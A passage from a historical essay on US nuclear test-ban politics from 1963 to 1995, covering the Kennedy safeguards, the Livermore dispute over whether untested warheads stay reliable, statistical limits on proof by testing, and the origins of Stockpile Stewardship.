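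Safeguard A promised "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests. This reassured the designers and the services, who wanted new warheads. *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's record of a closed hearing that October, gives the chiefs' criteria for judging whether the government kept its promises. The chiefs asked for an underground programme that would pursue as many as feasible of the aims the country would have pursued without a treaty.

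Safeguard B promised modern laboratories with research interesting enough to attract and keep good scientists. Strauss had warned in 1957 that the best people would drift away if tests stopped. The chiefs made that warning the basis of a funding request for "broad and forward-looking research programs" as well as new buildings.

Safeguard C promised that the United States would stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. The government was still embarrassed by its long delay in doing so after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The Joint Chiefs wanted to be able to test a weapon from the stockpile within about two months of a decision, a new design within three, and weapons effects within six.

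Safeguard D promised better detection of foreign tests, to reassure senators who expected the Soviet Union to cheat. Most of this work went to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, but some went to the laboratories. Los Alamos, for instance, helped develop the Vela satellites, which monitored the atmosphere and space for nuclear explosions.

A Senate subcommittee under John Stennis, a sceptic of the treaty, asked how the administration would carry out these promises. Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric replied on 23 August with criteria that repeated the chiefs' almost word for word, but generally changed "should" to "will". Stennis still opposed the treaty. The Senate's party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, then asked Kennedy for a promise of his own. In his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), he gave "unqualified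 and unequivocal assurances" that underground testing would go forward vigorously and that the weapons laboratories would stay strong. He also promised to continue the programme of peaceful nuclear explosions, one of Teller's favourite causes.

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than it needed. The Congressional Research Service considers the assurances instrumental in winning over Dirksen, the Republican leader, and the Senate as a whole. This is plausible, since many senators supported the treaty reluctantly, but nobody can say how many would have voted no without the assurances.

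### What the government paid for

The commission raised its planned spending on weapons for the fiscal year from $688 million to $783 million. It covered the increase by buying less uranium and using funds left over from the year before. The budget for full-scale tests more than doubled, from $94 million to $204 million.

About 60 per cent of that increase went to readiness for the atmospheric tests that the treaty forbade. The commission expected to spend $121 million on this over 20 months and $20 million to $25 million a year afterwards. It paid for aircraft fitted out as flying laboratories, for rockets and instruments, and for construction at Johnston Island, a small American base in the Pacific. The Defense Department was spending another $42 million there, mostly to enlarge the island with dredged material.

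Much of this work had begun before the treaty, because the commission had been preparing another series of Pacific tests. In June, a month before the Moscow talks, officials agreed that a naval airport project was an adequate "cover story" for the construction on Johnston Island, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Decisions, June 19* (1963). After the treaty, they could openly describe the same preparations as a safeguard.

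Gilpatric had told Stennis's committee that underground testing would expand beyond the level planned for the year, and the commission added $42.6 million for it. But the commission told the Joint Committee that this brought spending roughly back to the previous year's level. The expansion looked large because the original budget had included a cut.

The commission also asked for twelve construction projects costing $17.9 million. Livermore would get a $5.9 million building for radiochemistry, the analysis of radioactive samples, which designers used to learn how a device had performed. This building was clearly linked to the treaty, since samples from underground tests were harder to handle. Livermore's $255,000 cafeteria extension and a health laboratory at Los Alamos had weaker links to it.

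Congressman Craig Hosmer asked why the health laboratory had suddenly become urgent after the Budget Bureau had turned it down. General Austin Betts, who ran the commission's weapons programmes, replied that the government had deliberately decided to improve the laboratories to show their staff that the country still valued weapons work. Congressman John Anderson wondered whether officials were "resurrecting things in an effort to take advantage of a situation". Betts insisted the building was justified on its own merits, and Bradbury said it made technical sense and was not "purely a psychological problem".

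Anderson had a point, since the commission later acknowledged that it or the Budget Bureau had cut the health laboratory, the cafeteria extension and several other items from that year's original budget. The commission had asked all the laboratories for their requests on 22 August and had them by the next day. But the Budget Bureau refused Livermore a $4.75 million biomedical building. Asked by Hosmer whether a new rocket track would help keep top scientists while the ban was in force, Sandia's president answered "No" and agreed to wait.

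The readiness programme lasted much longer than the threat that had inspired it. Scientists on practice flights realised that their aircraft were good for studying solar eclipses, and from 1965 they flew eclipse missions too. In 1976 President Gerald Ford dropped the promise of a prompt return to atmospheric testing, and in 1993 Congress banned spending on the capability, which the United States had never used for a nuclear test.

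### What the treaty cost the laboratories

The Energy Department's register of American tests gives these yearly totals:

| Year | Tests |
|---|---:|
| 1957 | 32 |
| 1958 | 77 |
| 1959 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 |
| 1962 | 98 |
| 1963 | 47 |
| 1964 | 47 |
| 1965 | 39 |
| 1966 | 48 |
| 1967 | 42 |
| 1968 | 56 |
| 1969 | 46 |

The drop after 1962 looks severe partly because more than a third of that year's tests took place in the open air, in a rush to catch up after the moratorium. From 1964 through 1969 the country averaged 46 tests a year, more than in any year before 1963 except 1958 and 1962.

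The laboratories' need to study each result before the next test limited the pace more than the treaty did. At the October hearing Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, said the number of underground tests planned for the year was an upper limit and probably more than the laboratories would want. Bradbury said he would not fire shots without properly analysing the earlier ones. Foster doubted that Livermore and Los Alamos would complete the schedule, because each result tended to change the plan for the next test.

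The treaty still allowed large explosions underground. Betts expected to test up to about a megaton under Pahute Mesa, a remote part of the Nevada site, although a recent underground shot had already made people sway on the upper floors of an unfinished building in Las Vegas. McNamara thought designers could check weapons of 10 megatons or more by testing them underground at lower yield.

The treaty mainly limited research on weapons effects. Designers could no longer watch a high-altitude explosion disrupt radar, or expose a warhead in flight to the blast of another. Yet Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said in 1971 that underground tests since 1963 had given the country fairly reliable knowledge of how vulnerable its missiles were. He also said the tests had made an effective missile defence possible, which Teller had expected the treaty to prevent. Walske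 was defending a test programme at the time and had reason to praise it, but his account fits what Brown had predicted.

Teller never supported test bans. In *A ban on testing*, an interview recorded in 1996, he said he still felt that nobody should give up the knowledge that careful testing provides. But he also called Livermore's move to underground explosions a very important change.

### A precedent with a catch

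The safeguards became a lasting obligation. In 1977 the Joint Chiefs sent the Secretary of Defense their fifteenth report on how well the government was maintaining the safeguards, according to Department of Defense records. Later presidents attached updated versions to other test treaties, including the comprehensive ban in the 1990s.

The promises of 1963, though, did more to win over the chiefs and hesitant senators than to buy the laboratories' consent. The chiefs, not the laboratory directors, set the conditions. Bradbury based his case for the treaty on hope for peace, and Foster opposed it even though his laboratory stood to get almost half of the new construction money. The promises let the chiefs and senators tell their critics that the country was not letting down its guard.

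The bargain also made a complete ban harder to reach. Kennedy's letter left room for one, but the government had promised the services and the laboratories a vigorous programme of underground tests until then, with the staff and buildings to support it. A later president who wanted to end those tests would have to withdraw Kennedy's main promise and offer something else in its place.

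## 1977 to 1992: the argument over whether untested weapons stay reliable

Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 wanting to end all nuclear tests, including the underground ones that Kennedy had promised to continue. American, Soviet and British negotiators began work on a treaty in Geneva that October, and at first they made progress. According to *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987), the Soviet side agreed in principle to unmanned seismic stations on its territory, which it had refused for many years.

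This weakened the old objection that the Soviet Union would hide its tests in caverns. Von Hippel and colleagues, who favoured tight limits on testing, noticed that opponents of a ban turned to other arguments as monitoring improved. One was that nuclear weapons might stop working as they aged, and that nobody could be sure they worked without exploding some. Outsiders could study seismology and argue about hidden tests, but few could judge the condition of secret warheads.

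### The directors see the president

In June 1978 the Energy Secretary, James Schlesinger, brought the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, to the White House. Schlesinger had once chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and had little enthusiasm for a complete test ban. The directors told President Carter that they could not vouch for the weapons indefinitely without nuclear tests. In 1981, after retiring, Agnew told the magazine *Los Alamos Science* that he and Batzel had turned Carter around, which he thought was proved by the number of enemies they had made.

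Carter had started out wanting a lasting treaty, but by the end of that summer his government wanted a ban of only three years, with an exemption for tiny nuclear experiments like those Los Alamos had carried out in secret during the moratorium. Such a ban would have done the laboratories little harm, because they could have kept their designers and planned the next series of tests while they waited for it to expire.

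Agnew probably claimed too much, though. Carter had already cut the proposal to five years in May, before he met the directors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Schlesinger's department opposed a long ban. Carter also needed the chiefs' support for SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range missiles and bombers, and he had reason to avoid sending the Senate two disputed arms treaties at once. He signed SALT II in June 1979. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended any real chance that the Senate would approve either treaty. By then Herbert York, Livermore's first director, led the American delegation to the test ban talks, which stopped in late 1980 without a treaty. Ronald Reagan chose not to resume them.

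Still, von Hippel and colleagues, citing Carter's memoirs, conclude that worries about reliability played a key role in defeating his test ban. Most likely, the chiefs and Schlesinger would have resisted anyway, and the laboratory directors, Agnew and Batzel, gave them a technical argument that a president could not easily dismiss.

### Inspect, repair and rebuild

Three other weapons scientists wrote to Carter in August 1978 to challenge that argument. Norris Bradbury had run Los Alamos for 25 years and had testified for the 1963 treaty. Carson Mark had headed the laboratory's theoretical division, and Richard Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb.

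They replied that the laboratories had rarely relied on nuclear explosions to check old weapons. Technicians took sample warheads apart and looked for corrosion, cracks and other changes. They tested the parts that surround the nuclear explosive, such as fuses and detonators, and they could set off the high explosive around a core that would not produce a chain reaction. If a part had deteriorated, a factory could make a new one to the original specification, and a design that had worked in its nuclear tests should then work again. Engineers would have to resist improving the design, because even a sensible change might raise a question that only a nuclear test could answer.

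The government's own figures supported them. Officials told the Senate in 1986 that only eight tests since 1970 had been done to correct defects in stockpiled weapons. Von Hippel and colleagues guessed that about eight more had been done to find out how serious a suspected defect was. Together, that makes roughly one reliability test a year, out of about 20 tests a year of all kinds. In the 1980s the laboratories also began an annual "stockpile confidence" test, but the National Academies later pointed out that all but two of these used newly made weapons. Tests of new weapons could show whether they had been made properly, but revealed little about ageing.

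So a ban would mainly have stopped the development of new weapons. C. Paul Robinson, a senior Los Alamos official, openly defended that work in 1985, telling Congress that the country might need warheads that could manoeuvre past Soviet defences, burrow into the ground or disable electronics with microwaves. This case for testing was coherent, but it depended on whether the United States needed such weapons, which physicists have no special authority to decide. The question of reliability, by contrast, sounded purely technical.

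### Two reports from one laboratory

Congress returned to the subject after Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped his country's tests in August 1985. The House of Representatives voted a year later to cut off money for American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union accepted the same limit and allowed monitoring stations. Negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the provision, but the House passed it again in May 1987.

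In March 1987 Aspin, four House colleagues and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a second opinion on reliability. They asked Batzel to have it studied by Ray Kidder, the Livermore physicist who doubted that weapons needed testing to stay reliable. Batzel agreed, but said Kidder had no recent experience of designing weapons and had never been responsible for judging the condition of deployed ones. He therefore asked George Miller, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, to write a separate report. Both studies appeared in October.

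The legislators had asked whether past defects proved that the country needed nuclear tests to find or correct them, and whether inspection, non-nuclear tests and rebuilding would be enough. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) answered yes to the first question. To the second they answered a qualified yes for the short term and "a definite 'no' over the longer term". They thought the short term might last only three to five years, because scientists' judgment would decline without tests to correct it.

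Kidder (1987), in *Maintaining the US Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought the much-cited defects of the past had little if any relevance to the weapons of 1987, which he considered robust enough that the country could trust rebuilt copies without a nuclear test.

### Counting the defects

Miller and colleagues reported that 15 of the 41 weapon designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to identify or resolve a problem. They wrote that in three-quarters of these cases, the problem came to light only because testing was still going on.

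There is some reason to doubt that second figure. Paul Brown, one of the three, had published the same 75 per cent a year earlier, but as the share of problems that nuclear testing had "discovered and/or corrected", a much looser standard. The 1987 report's table is also loose, because it groups problems that tests identified with those they only evaluated.

The report's case histories allow a rough recount. In the table below, W marks a missile warhead or artillery shell and B marks a bomb. The first row lists the weapons in which a nuclear test revealed at least one problem.

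| How designers first learned of a problem | Weapons | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| A nuclear test of that weapon surprised them | W45, W47, W52, W80, W84, B43, B61 | 7 |
| Tests of similar weapons raised a worry about ageing | B28/W49, W44, W50, W59, B57 | 5 |
| Inspection, analysis or trouble in manufacturing | W68, W79, one warhead too secret to name | 3 |

On this count, nuclear tests directly revealed a problem in just under half of the fifteen designs. The share reaches roughly three-quarters only if the five weapons in the second row are included. Those five, like the W45 and the B43, could lose more yield than designers expected as a radioactive component decayed. Tests of an aged W45 and an aged B43 each gave only half the expected yield. The discovery was important because it affected seven types of weapon, but the report counts this single discovery seven times.

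Steve Fetter, a physicist who supported a ban, erred in the other direction. He wrote in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (1992) that a nuclear test had revealed a problem in a stockpiled weapon only once, and that other tests had only assessed problems people already suspected. This is hard to reconcile with the W45, B43, W52 and W84, each of which gave a disappointing yield after entering service. Both sides seem to have chosen the definition that helped them.

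### Weapons that entered service too soon

The age of these weapons matters more than the exact count. Nine of the fifteen were in service by 1964, and designers had worked on several of them during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

The W52, a warhead for an Army missile, is the clearest case. In 1959 two accidental explosions at Los Alamos killed six people and showed that the type of high explosive in the W52's primary was dangerously sensitive. Designers switched to a safer explosive and checked the change with computers and non-nuclear experiments. They were so confident that they did not test the weapon as soon as the moratorium ended, and the Army received it in April 1962. When Los Alamos finally tested one, it produced only a fraction of its intended yield. A redesigned version passed its test within three months.

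Livermore had similar trouble with the W47, the Polaris warhead whose safety problem the moratorium had left unsolved. Since designers could not test a safer primary, they added a mechanical device to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. Parts of the device corroded, and in many of the sampled warheads it would not fully release. A large fraction of the warheads on Polaris submarines would have been duds, and the number was growing. Technicians found the fault by inspection, but Livermore fixed it with a different primary, which it certified with a nuclear test.

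In an earlier paper, *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, Kidder argued that the W45, W47 and W52 had all entered the stockpile without adequate testing. So three of the fifteen designs belong in this category on a strict count, and as many as nine on a generous one that includes everything in service by 1964. Fetter found that two-thirds of the problems were design errors, all found and corrected within four years of first production. These faults in new weapons show that a country should not deploy an unfinished design just as a test ban begins, but they provide little evidence about the reliability of a tested weapon after twenty years in storage.

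Miller and colleagues replied, reasonably, that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested", because nobody can afford to test it under every condition it might meet. In each of these cases the experts had believed at the time that they had tested enough, though it was easy to call the testing inadequate once the weapon had failed.

They also had recent examples. In the early 1980s, Los Alamos was about to deploy the W80, a cruise missile warhead, when designers tested one at the lowest temperature it would face in service. The primary released too little energy to ignite the secondary. Non-nuclear experiments at the same temperature had shown nothing wrong, and in 1987 computers still could not reproduce the failure from basic physics. The W84, another cruise missile warhead, had a lower yield than expected after a year in the field. Nobody could trace the loss to any of the small changes between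 the prototype and the production model.

The W80 test weakens the case for relying on computers and non-nuclear experiments alone. It is weaker evidence that old weapons need testing, because the government had not yet deployed the warhead and development tests are meant to find such problems. The W84 is more troubling because experienced designers had approved every known change and could not explain the test result.

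### Could a factory make the same weapon twice?

The W84 mattered to the dispute because Kidder's plan, like the one in the 1978 letter, relied on rebuilding weapons. Miller and colleagues thought exact copies were impossible because suppliers go out of business, health rules forbid old materials, and workers fill gaps in the written instructions with knowledge they never write down.

They drew a comparison with the Polaris missile, whose rocket motors American firms had to start making again for Britain in the 1980s, 19 years after production had stopped. The manufacturers tried to copy the originals closely, but one company no longer made an insulating material, so they bought it elsewhere. The new material met every written requirement but wore away much faster than the old one when they fired a complete motor, and they had to make the insulation thicker.

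Routine inspection showed that the high explosive in the W68, a warhead carried on Poseidon submarine missiles, was breaking down and damaging the detonators. Livermore could have rebuilt the warheads with fresh explosive of the same kind, but the Navy would have had to replace it about every five years. Livermore instead chose a more stable explosive that it had tried during the original development, and it tested a rebuilt warhead. The yield was lower than expected, and the laboratory never found the cause. It judged the yield acceptable and told the Navy to strictly follow certain maintenance procedures.

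Kidder argued that nobody had needed a nuclear test to identify or correct the W68's problem. He was right that inspection had found it. The rebuilt W68 also differed from the original, because Livermore had changed the explosive and some other materials. Miller and his co-authors saw such changes as the difficulty, because factories end up making them in practice and an unexplained loss of yield shows that even experts can misjudge them.

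Yet according to Fetter, Batzel told the Senate in 1986 that the country could rebuild weapons, given enough time and money. The 1987 report conceded that experienced designers could rebuild a weapon and expect it to perform about as well as the original, and that the laboratories had fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test. The two sides were therefore closer on the engineering than their conclusions suggest. They differed mainly over what would happen once the people with test experience had retired.

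That question was harder to settle with evidence. Miller and his co-authors cited the moratorium, saying that the laboratories had begun to lose skilled people within three years. But the record number of tests in 1962 counts against this, as it does against Strauss's similar warning. Fetter doubted that scientists would lose faith in their own judgment without tests. He thought they might become too confident, since no experiment could prove them wrong. That danger is real, as the W52 illustrates, but it is the opposite of the directors' warning that they would be unable to vouch for the weapons.

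The armed services' choices also created some of the need for testing. The Defense Department gave designers a ranked list of requirements for each warhead. Nuclear safety came first, then size and weight, and reliability came fourth. Ease of rebuilding joined the list only in 1982, without a rank. Making a warhead as light as possible leaves less margin for a weak primary. Miller and colleagues agreed that the laboratories could design sturdier weapons that depended less on tests, but these would be heavier, and the services might need new missiles to carry them.

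In 1987, a committee of scientists that advised the University of California, which ran both design laboratories, examined the dispute. Its members included York and Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's former aide. The committee agreed that the laboratories could not have kept full confidence in the stockpile without nuclear tests, and it rejected an accusation that designers had deliberately made weapons that would need testing. The university had an interest in these findings, but York's agreement is still some evidence for them because he had spent two years trying to negotiate a test ban.

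Both reports recommended preparing for a test ban. Kidder wanted the government to fund a programme to secure the materials and skills for rebuilding weapons. Miller and his co-authors wanted more nuclear tests, and noted that Carter had approved such a plan in principle in 1980. It would have raised the number of tests by half for two years, and by another quarter after that, to get the laboratories ready for a ban. Carter never asked Congress to endorse it. Testing budgets rose under Reagan, but most of Livermore's extra money went to research on beam weapons powered by nuclear explosions for Reagan's missile defence programme. The laboratory's leaders complained that this had forced them to cut back tests aimed at understanding reliability.

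Later experience favours Kidder on the main point. After becoming director of Livermore, Miller wrote in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that the United States had kept its confidence in the stockpile since 1992 without nuclear tests. But he credited a large research programme, so this does not show that Kidder's much simpler plan would have worked on its own.

### What a successful test proves

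Much of the public debate assumed that nuclear tests proved the stockpile reliable. Some simple statistics show why they could not.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2006) describes a weapon's reliability as the probability that it will reach its target and explode at or near its design yield, usually within 10 per cent. A warhead that explodes with three-quarters of its design yield counts as a failure under this definition, even though it would destroy a city.

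If a fraction *r* of all warheads of one type would explode properly, and designers test *n* of them picked at random, the chance that every test succeeds is *r*ⁿ. This ignores failures of the missile. If only half the warheads worked, five tests in a row would succeed about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Five successes therefore make it hard to believe that only half of them work.

Statisticians usually rule out any value of *r* that would produce such a run of successes less than 5 per cent of the time. The lowest value they cannot rule out is the one for which *r*ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

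*r* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95 per cent lower bound on reliability when all *n* tests succeed:

| Tests, all successful | Lower bound on reliability |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Five successful tests alone thus cannot rule out a stockpile in which 45 per cent of the warheads are duds, though they do not suggest that the failure rate is that high.

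According to the 1987 Livermore report, the laboratories usually tested a design fewer than ten times in its life, so even a perfect record would show only that at least 72 per cent of the warheads worked. The country had 28 types of warhead at the time, and demonstrating 95 per cent reliability for each would have taken 59 successful tests per type, or 1,652 in all. That is about 600 more tests than the United States has ever carried out. At the pace of the 1980s, the programme would have taken almost a century, and the first warheads to pass would have been very old by the end.

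Miller and colleagues wrote that the country could not carry out enough tests to get statistically significant results for any weapon, and von Hippel and colleagues, on the other side of the argument, called the necessary number prohibitive. Confidence in American weapons had always come mainly from understanding how they worked and inspecting their parts closely. Supporters of a ban concluded that the country would lose little by giving up tests, while the laboratories concluded that everything depended on expert judgment and that experts needed tests to check it.

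The formula does understate the value of nuclear tests in some ways. It treats each one as a pass or fail, but a test also measures yield. If a primary produces far more energy than the secondary needs, designers learn more than they would from a narrow success. They can also test in harsh conditions, such as extreme cold, where a success counts for more than it would in average conditions.

A single test can also expose a mistake that every copy of a weapon shares. All the W80s of the original design would presumably have failed in the cold, so exploding one was enough to reveal the fault. But if one warhead in ten has a corroded part, a few explosions will probably miss the problem, while technicians who open several dozen warheads will almost certainly find it. Nuclear tests are therefore good for catching errors in a new or altered design but poor for measuring how well a stockpile is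 ageing, the purpose the public heard most about.

How much reliability a country needs depends on its strategy as well as on physics. The Energy Department opposed a ban in 1987 partly because American plans called for destroying heavily protected Soviet military targets, and a weak warhead matters a great deal when the target is a missile silo. A government that only wants to deter an attack can tolerate more doubt, because an enemy would still feel unsafe if it learned that a fifth of the weapons aimed at it might not work.

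Von Hippel and colleagues proposed a compromise that would limit most tests to one kiloton but allow about one test a year of 5 to 15 kilotons to check reliability. This would have met the stated worry about old weapons and stopped most work on new ones. Harold Brown, who had directed Livermore and served as Carter's Secretary of Defense, came to support something similar. Livermore's leaders still objected, arguing that even 15 kilotons was too low to certify a thermonuclear weapon fully. They also warned that any tight limit would drive away good designers.

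### The Soviet Union stops, and Congress follows

Gorbachev's halt lasted 18 months. The Reagan administration refused to join it, and *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) reports that the Soviet military then pressed Gorbachev into resuming tests. Soviet citizens did more than American diplomats to stop the tests again. In February 1989 an underground explosion in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas, and public anger there forced the government to close its main test site. The government moved testing to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya but conducted only one test there, in October 1990, amid international protests. A year later Gorbachev announced another halt. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, extended it after the Soviet Union collapsed and asked the United States to stop testing too.

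This removed much of the case for new American weapons, and the argument shifted towards safety. In several aircraft accidents the chemical explosive in a bomb had gone off and scattered plutonium, without causing a nuclear explosion. The laboratories had developed an insensitive explosive that would not go off in a crash, but most older designs lacked it, and redesigning them to use it required nuclear tests. In 1990 an expert panel under Sidney Drell told the U.S. Congress that the government had fixed many safety problems but more remained.

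Safety was a better argument for testing than reliability in one respect, because rebuilding a weapon to the same design would not make it safer. But it justified only a limited number of tests. Kidder wrote two reports in 1991 on how many tests the safety improvements would take. Drawing on his work, Fetter estimated 4 to 13 tests over two or three years. Legislators could allow that many and still set a date for the last one.

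In 1992 Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon who had seen Hiroshima as a young naval officer a month after the bombing, sponsored an amendment with two Democrats, James Exon of Nebraska, who sat on the Armed Services Committee, and George Mitchell, the majority leader. It stopped American tests for nine months, then allowed up to five a year for three years, fifteen in all, of which up to three could be British. A safety test had to be for adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. For a reliability test, the president had to certify that it was vital to national security. All testing would end on 30 September 1996 unless another country was still testing.

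The Democratic majorities in Congress passed the amendment as part of a spending bill, and President George H. W. Bush signed it very reluctantly in October. The bill also funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. Von Hippel (1995), in *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, explains that Bush needed Texas to win re-election that November and could not risk rejecting the bill.

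The moratorium came from a law that Bush did not want. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Sidney Drell* (2007), Drell instead said that Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, called it because they saw no need for new designs. They may well have lost interest in new designs, but Drell gives them too much credit for the halt.

The laboratories had helped to stop Carter's test ban, but they failed to stop the amendment, partly because an amendment to a spending bill, unlike a treaty, needs only a simple majority in each house. A veto would have helped the amendment's opponents, since Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override one, but the bill's money for the collider gave Bush a strong reason not to veto it. The laboratories had also lost their main rival in weapons design, and legislators could now cite a Livermore physicist who disagreed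 with Livermore's management.

The fifteen permitted tests were a partial concession to opponents' concerns about safety and reliability. The sponsors had accepted that the country might need to test for a few more years before it stopped for good.

On 23 September 1992, shortly before Bush signed the bill, Los Alamos exploded a device called Divider beneath the Nevada desert, with a yield of less than 20 kilotons. Crews were also preparing a British test, Icecap, for the following spring. They had drilled a hole 1,600 feet deep and planned to chill a warhead with dry ice to see whether the cold of space would weaken it. Bill Clinton, who defeated Bush that November, decided not to use any of the tests the bill permitted, and Divider remains the last American nuclear test.

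## 1993 to 1995: how the laboratories came to accept a zero-yield ban

Clinton's advisers at first planned to use all 15 tests that Congress had allowed. National Security Council staff drew up the plan with the weapons laboratories and the Defense Department. Livermore and Los Alamos would get six tests each, and Britain three. In the spring of 1993 the plan went to the new Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, for her signature.

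O'Leary was a lawyer who had worked as a prosecutor and helped run an electricity company. She had no background in nuclear weapons, although weapons and the clean-up of old plutonium plants took up two-thirds of her department's budget. She astonished her staff by declining to sign until she had learned more.

### Two afternoons in May

O'Leary asked the laboratories to defend the tests to outside experts in a secure basement room at her department's headquarters. One was the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, who describes the meetings in *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2020). He had written a paper arguing that the country needed no more tests, and the disarmament activist Daniel Ellsberg had passed it to senior officials. Von Hippel had never held a security clearance, so O'Leary gave him one without the usual background check.

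He suggested that she also invite Ray Kidder, the Livermore physicist who had contradicted his own laboratory in 1987 and had since retired. The other two outsiders were Sidney Drell, who had led the 1990 study of warhead safety, and James Schlesinger, who had brought two laboratory directors to the White House in 1978 to argue against Carter's test ban.

George Miller of Livermore and John Immele of Los Alamos, who ran their laboratories' weapons programmes, presented the tests one by one while their directors looked on. The Livermore team brought a full-size model of a warhead, cut in half lengthways. Miller noticed von Hippel staring at it and told him, "Now, we've got you, Frank!" Miller said that because von Hippel had seen secret designs, he could no longer write about them for the public.

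Miller later told von Hippel that some of the tests were meant to help put the safer, insensitive explosive into the Navy's missile warheads, and others to check one weapon of each type in the stockpile. He said the laboratories also wanted to try designs with wider performance margins, fill gaps in their understanding of the physics, and study the kinds of bomb that other countries might build.

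Much of this went beyond the narrow purposes that the 1992 law allowed. Two tests of safer warheads for the Navy's Trident missiles had a sound purpose, but the Navy did not want the new warheads. It had never had an accident that scattered plutonium, and it would have had to pay for new flight tests. Kidder and von Hippel were sceptical of the rest because one more explosion of each weapon type would prove almost nothing statistically, and the laboratories did not seem to have a specific concern about any weapon.

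Drell and Schlesinger supported the tests anyway, for political reasons. Drell thought that a test ban treaty could not get through the Senate without the laboratory directors' support, and he was willing to let them have their 15 tests in return for it. Schlesinger wanted Britain to be able to test and thought the United States might as well test too. Someone also warned that senators might reject a treaty if the government carried out no safety or reliability tests first, because the laboratories had long insisted that such tests were necessary. Von Hippel found this ironic, but the warning was realistic, because the laboratories' past advice carried political weight whether or not it was right.

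Von Hippel recalls that Al Narath, the head of Sandia, then told O'Leary that the laboratories could see things her way if she gave them as much money for not testing as they had been getting for testing. Von Hippel published this recollection more than 25 years later, paraphrasing Narath, and he had opposed the laboratories on testing for years. But his 1995 account, written less than two years after the meeting, already traces Stockpile Stewardship to it, though without mentioning Narath's remark. Narath could make such an offer more easily than the other directors because Sandia does not design nuclear explosives and had less to lose from a ban.

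### Clinton extends the halt

O'Leary recommended against the tests, and the question went to the president. Von Hippel later heard that the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of State all wanted to go ahead, the Secretary of State because Britain thought it needed its three tests. Jack Gibbons, the president's science adviser, and John Holum, head of the government's arms control agency, supported O'Leary, and Clinton sided with them.

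In *The President's Radio Address* of 3 July, Clinton (1993) said that American nuclear weapons were safe and reliable. He conceded that more tests could improve them somewhat and help prepare for a ban. But he said that testing would also lead other countries to resume and would undercut US efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He extended the moratorium until at least September 1994, on condition that no other country tested, and promised to "explore other means" of keeping confidence in the weapons.

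China tested a nuclear weapon on 5 October 1993. The same day, Clinton ordered the Energy Department to prepare for possible American tests in 1994, as the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993) announced. Von Hippel, who had just joined the White House science office, argued in a memo that an American test would lead Russia and Britain to resume testing. Clinton never ordered a test. Early in 1995 he extended the moratorium until a test ban treaty took effect, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Clinton Softens Stance On Nuclear Testing Ban*.

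By then the laboratories had little hope of getting their tests back. They could have appealed over O'Leary's head in 1993, but the president wanted a test ban and so did the Democratic majorities in both houses of Congress. The laboratories' leaders turned to what would replace testing.

### The Reis plan

Victor Reis had attended the May meetings as the Pentagon's head of research. He soon moved to the Energy Department to run its weapons programmes, and there he chaired a small team that planned the replacement. Most of the team were senior managers of the laboratories that would receive the money. Immele and John Browne came from Los Alamos, Miller and Dick Fortner from Livermore, and Roger Hagengruber and Gerry Yonas from Sandia. Immele and Miller had just argued for the 15 tests, and Browne and Miller would later direct their laboratories.

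Reis and colleagues explain that the team expected the stockpile to shrink to between 1,500 and 5,000 weapons over 20 years, with no major change in weapon types. The laboratories would have to understand nuclear explosions well enough to find and correct problems that arose as these weapons aged. They would also advise the president on whether the country needed to test again, and carry out the tests if it did.

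The team had to work quickly. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, explains why in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, recorded in 2001. Confidence in the weapons rested on the people who had designed and tested them, and the laboratories needed new tools before those people retired or died, so that they could try the tools and judge the results. Hecker expected this to keep confidence at an acceptable level at best, and did not think it could ever match what testing had provided.

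The team recommended one major new facility for each laboratory. Livermore would get the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser. Los Alamos would get a machine to X-ray mock primaries as they implode, and Sandia would get a centre for microelectronics and other tiny components. Each laboratory would also get its own high-performance computer. All three facilities were much larger versions of projects already under way at the laboratories. Von Hippel, citing the weapons physicist Richard Garwin, writes that each director had specified the investments essential to his support for a test ban.

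The planners estimated that the programme would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the nuclear testing programme had. They must have counted more than the tests themselves, since the 17 or so tests conducted each year in the 1980s together cost at most about $850 million. The rest presumably paid for the laboratories' staff and buildings and other parts of the weapons complex. Reis and colleagues say that there would be no "peace dividend".

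When von Hippel arrived at the White House in September 1993, Robert Bell, a former Senate aide on the National Security Council staff, was holding the budget office to at least $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons work. Bell thought officials should not second-guess how the laboratories spent it.

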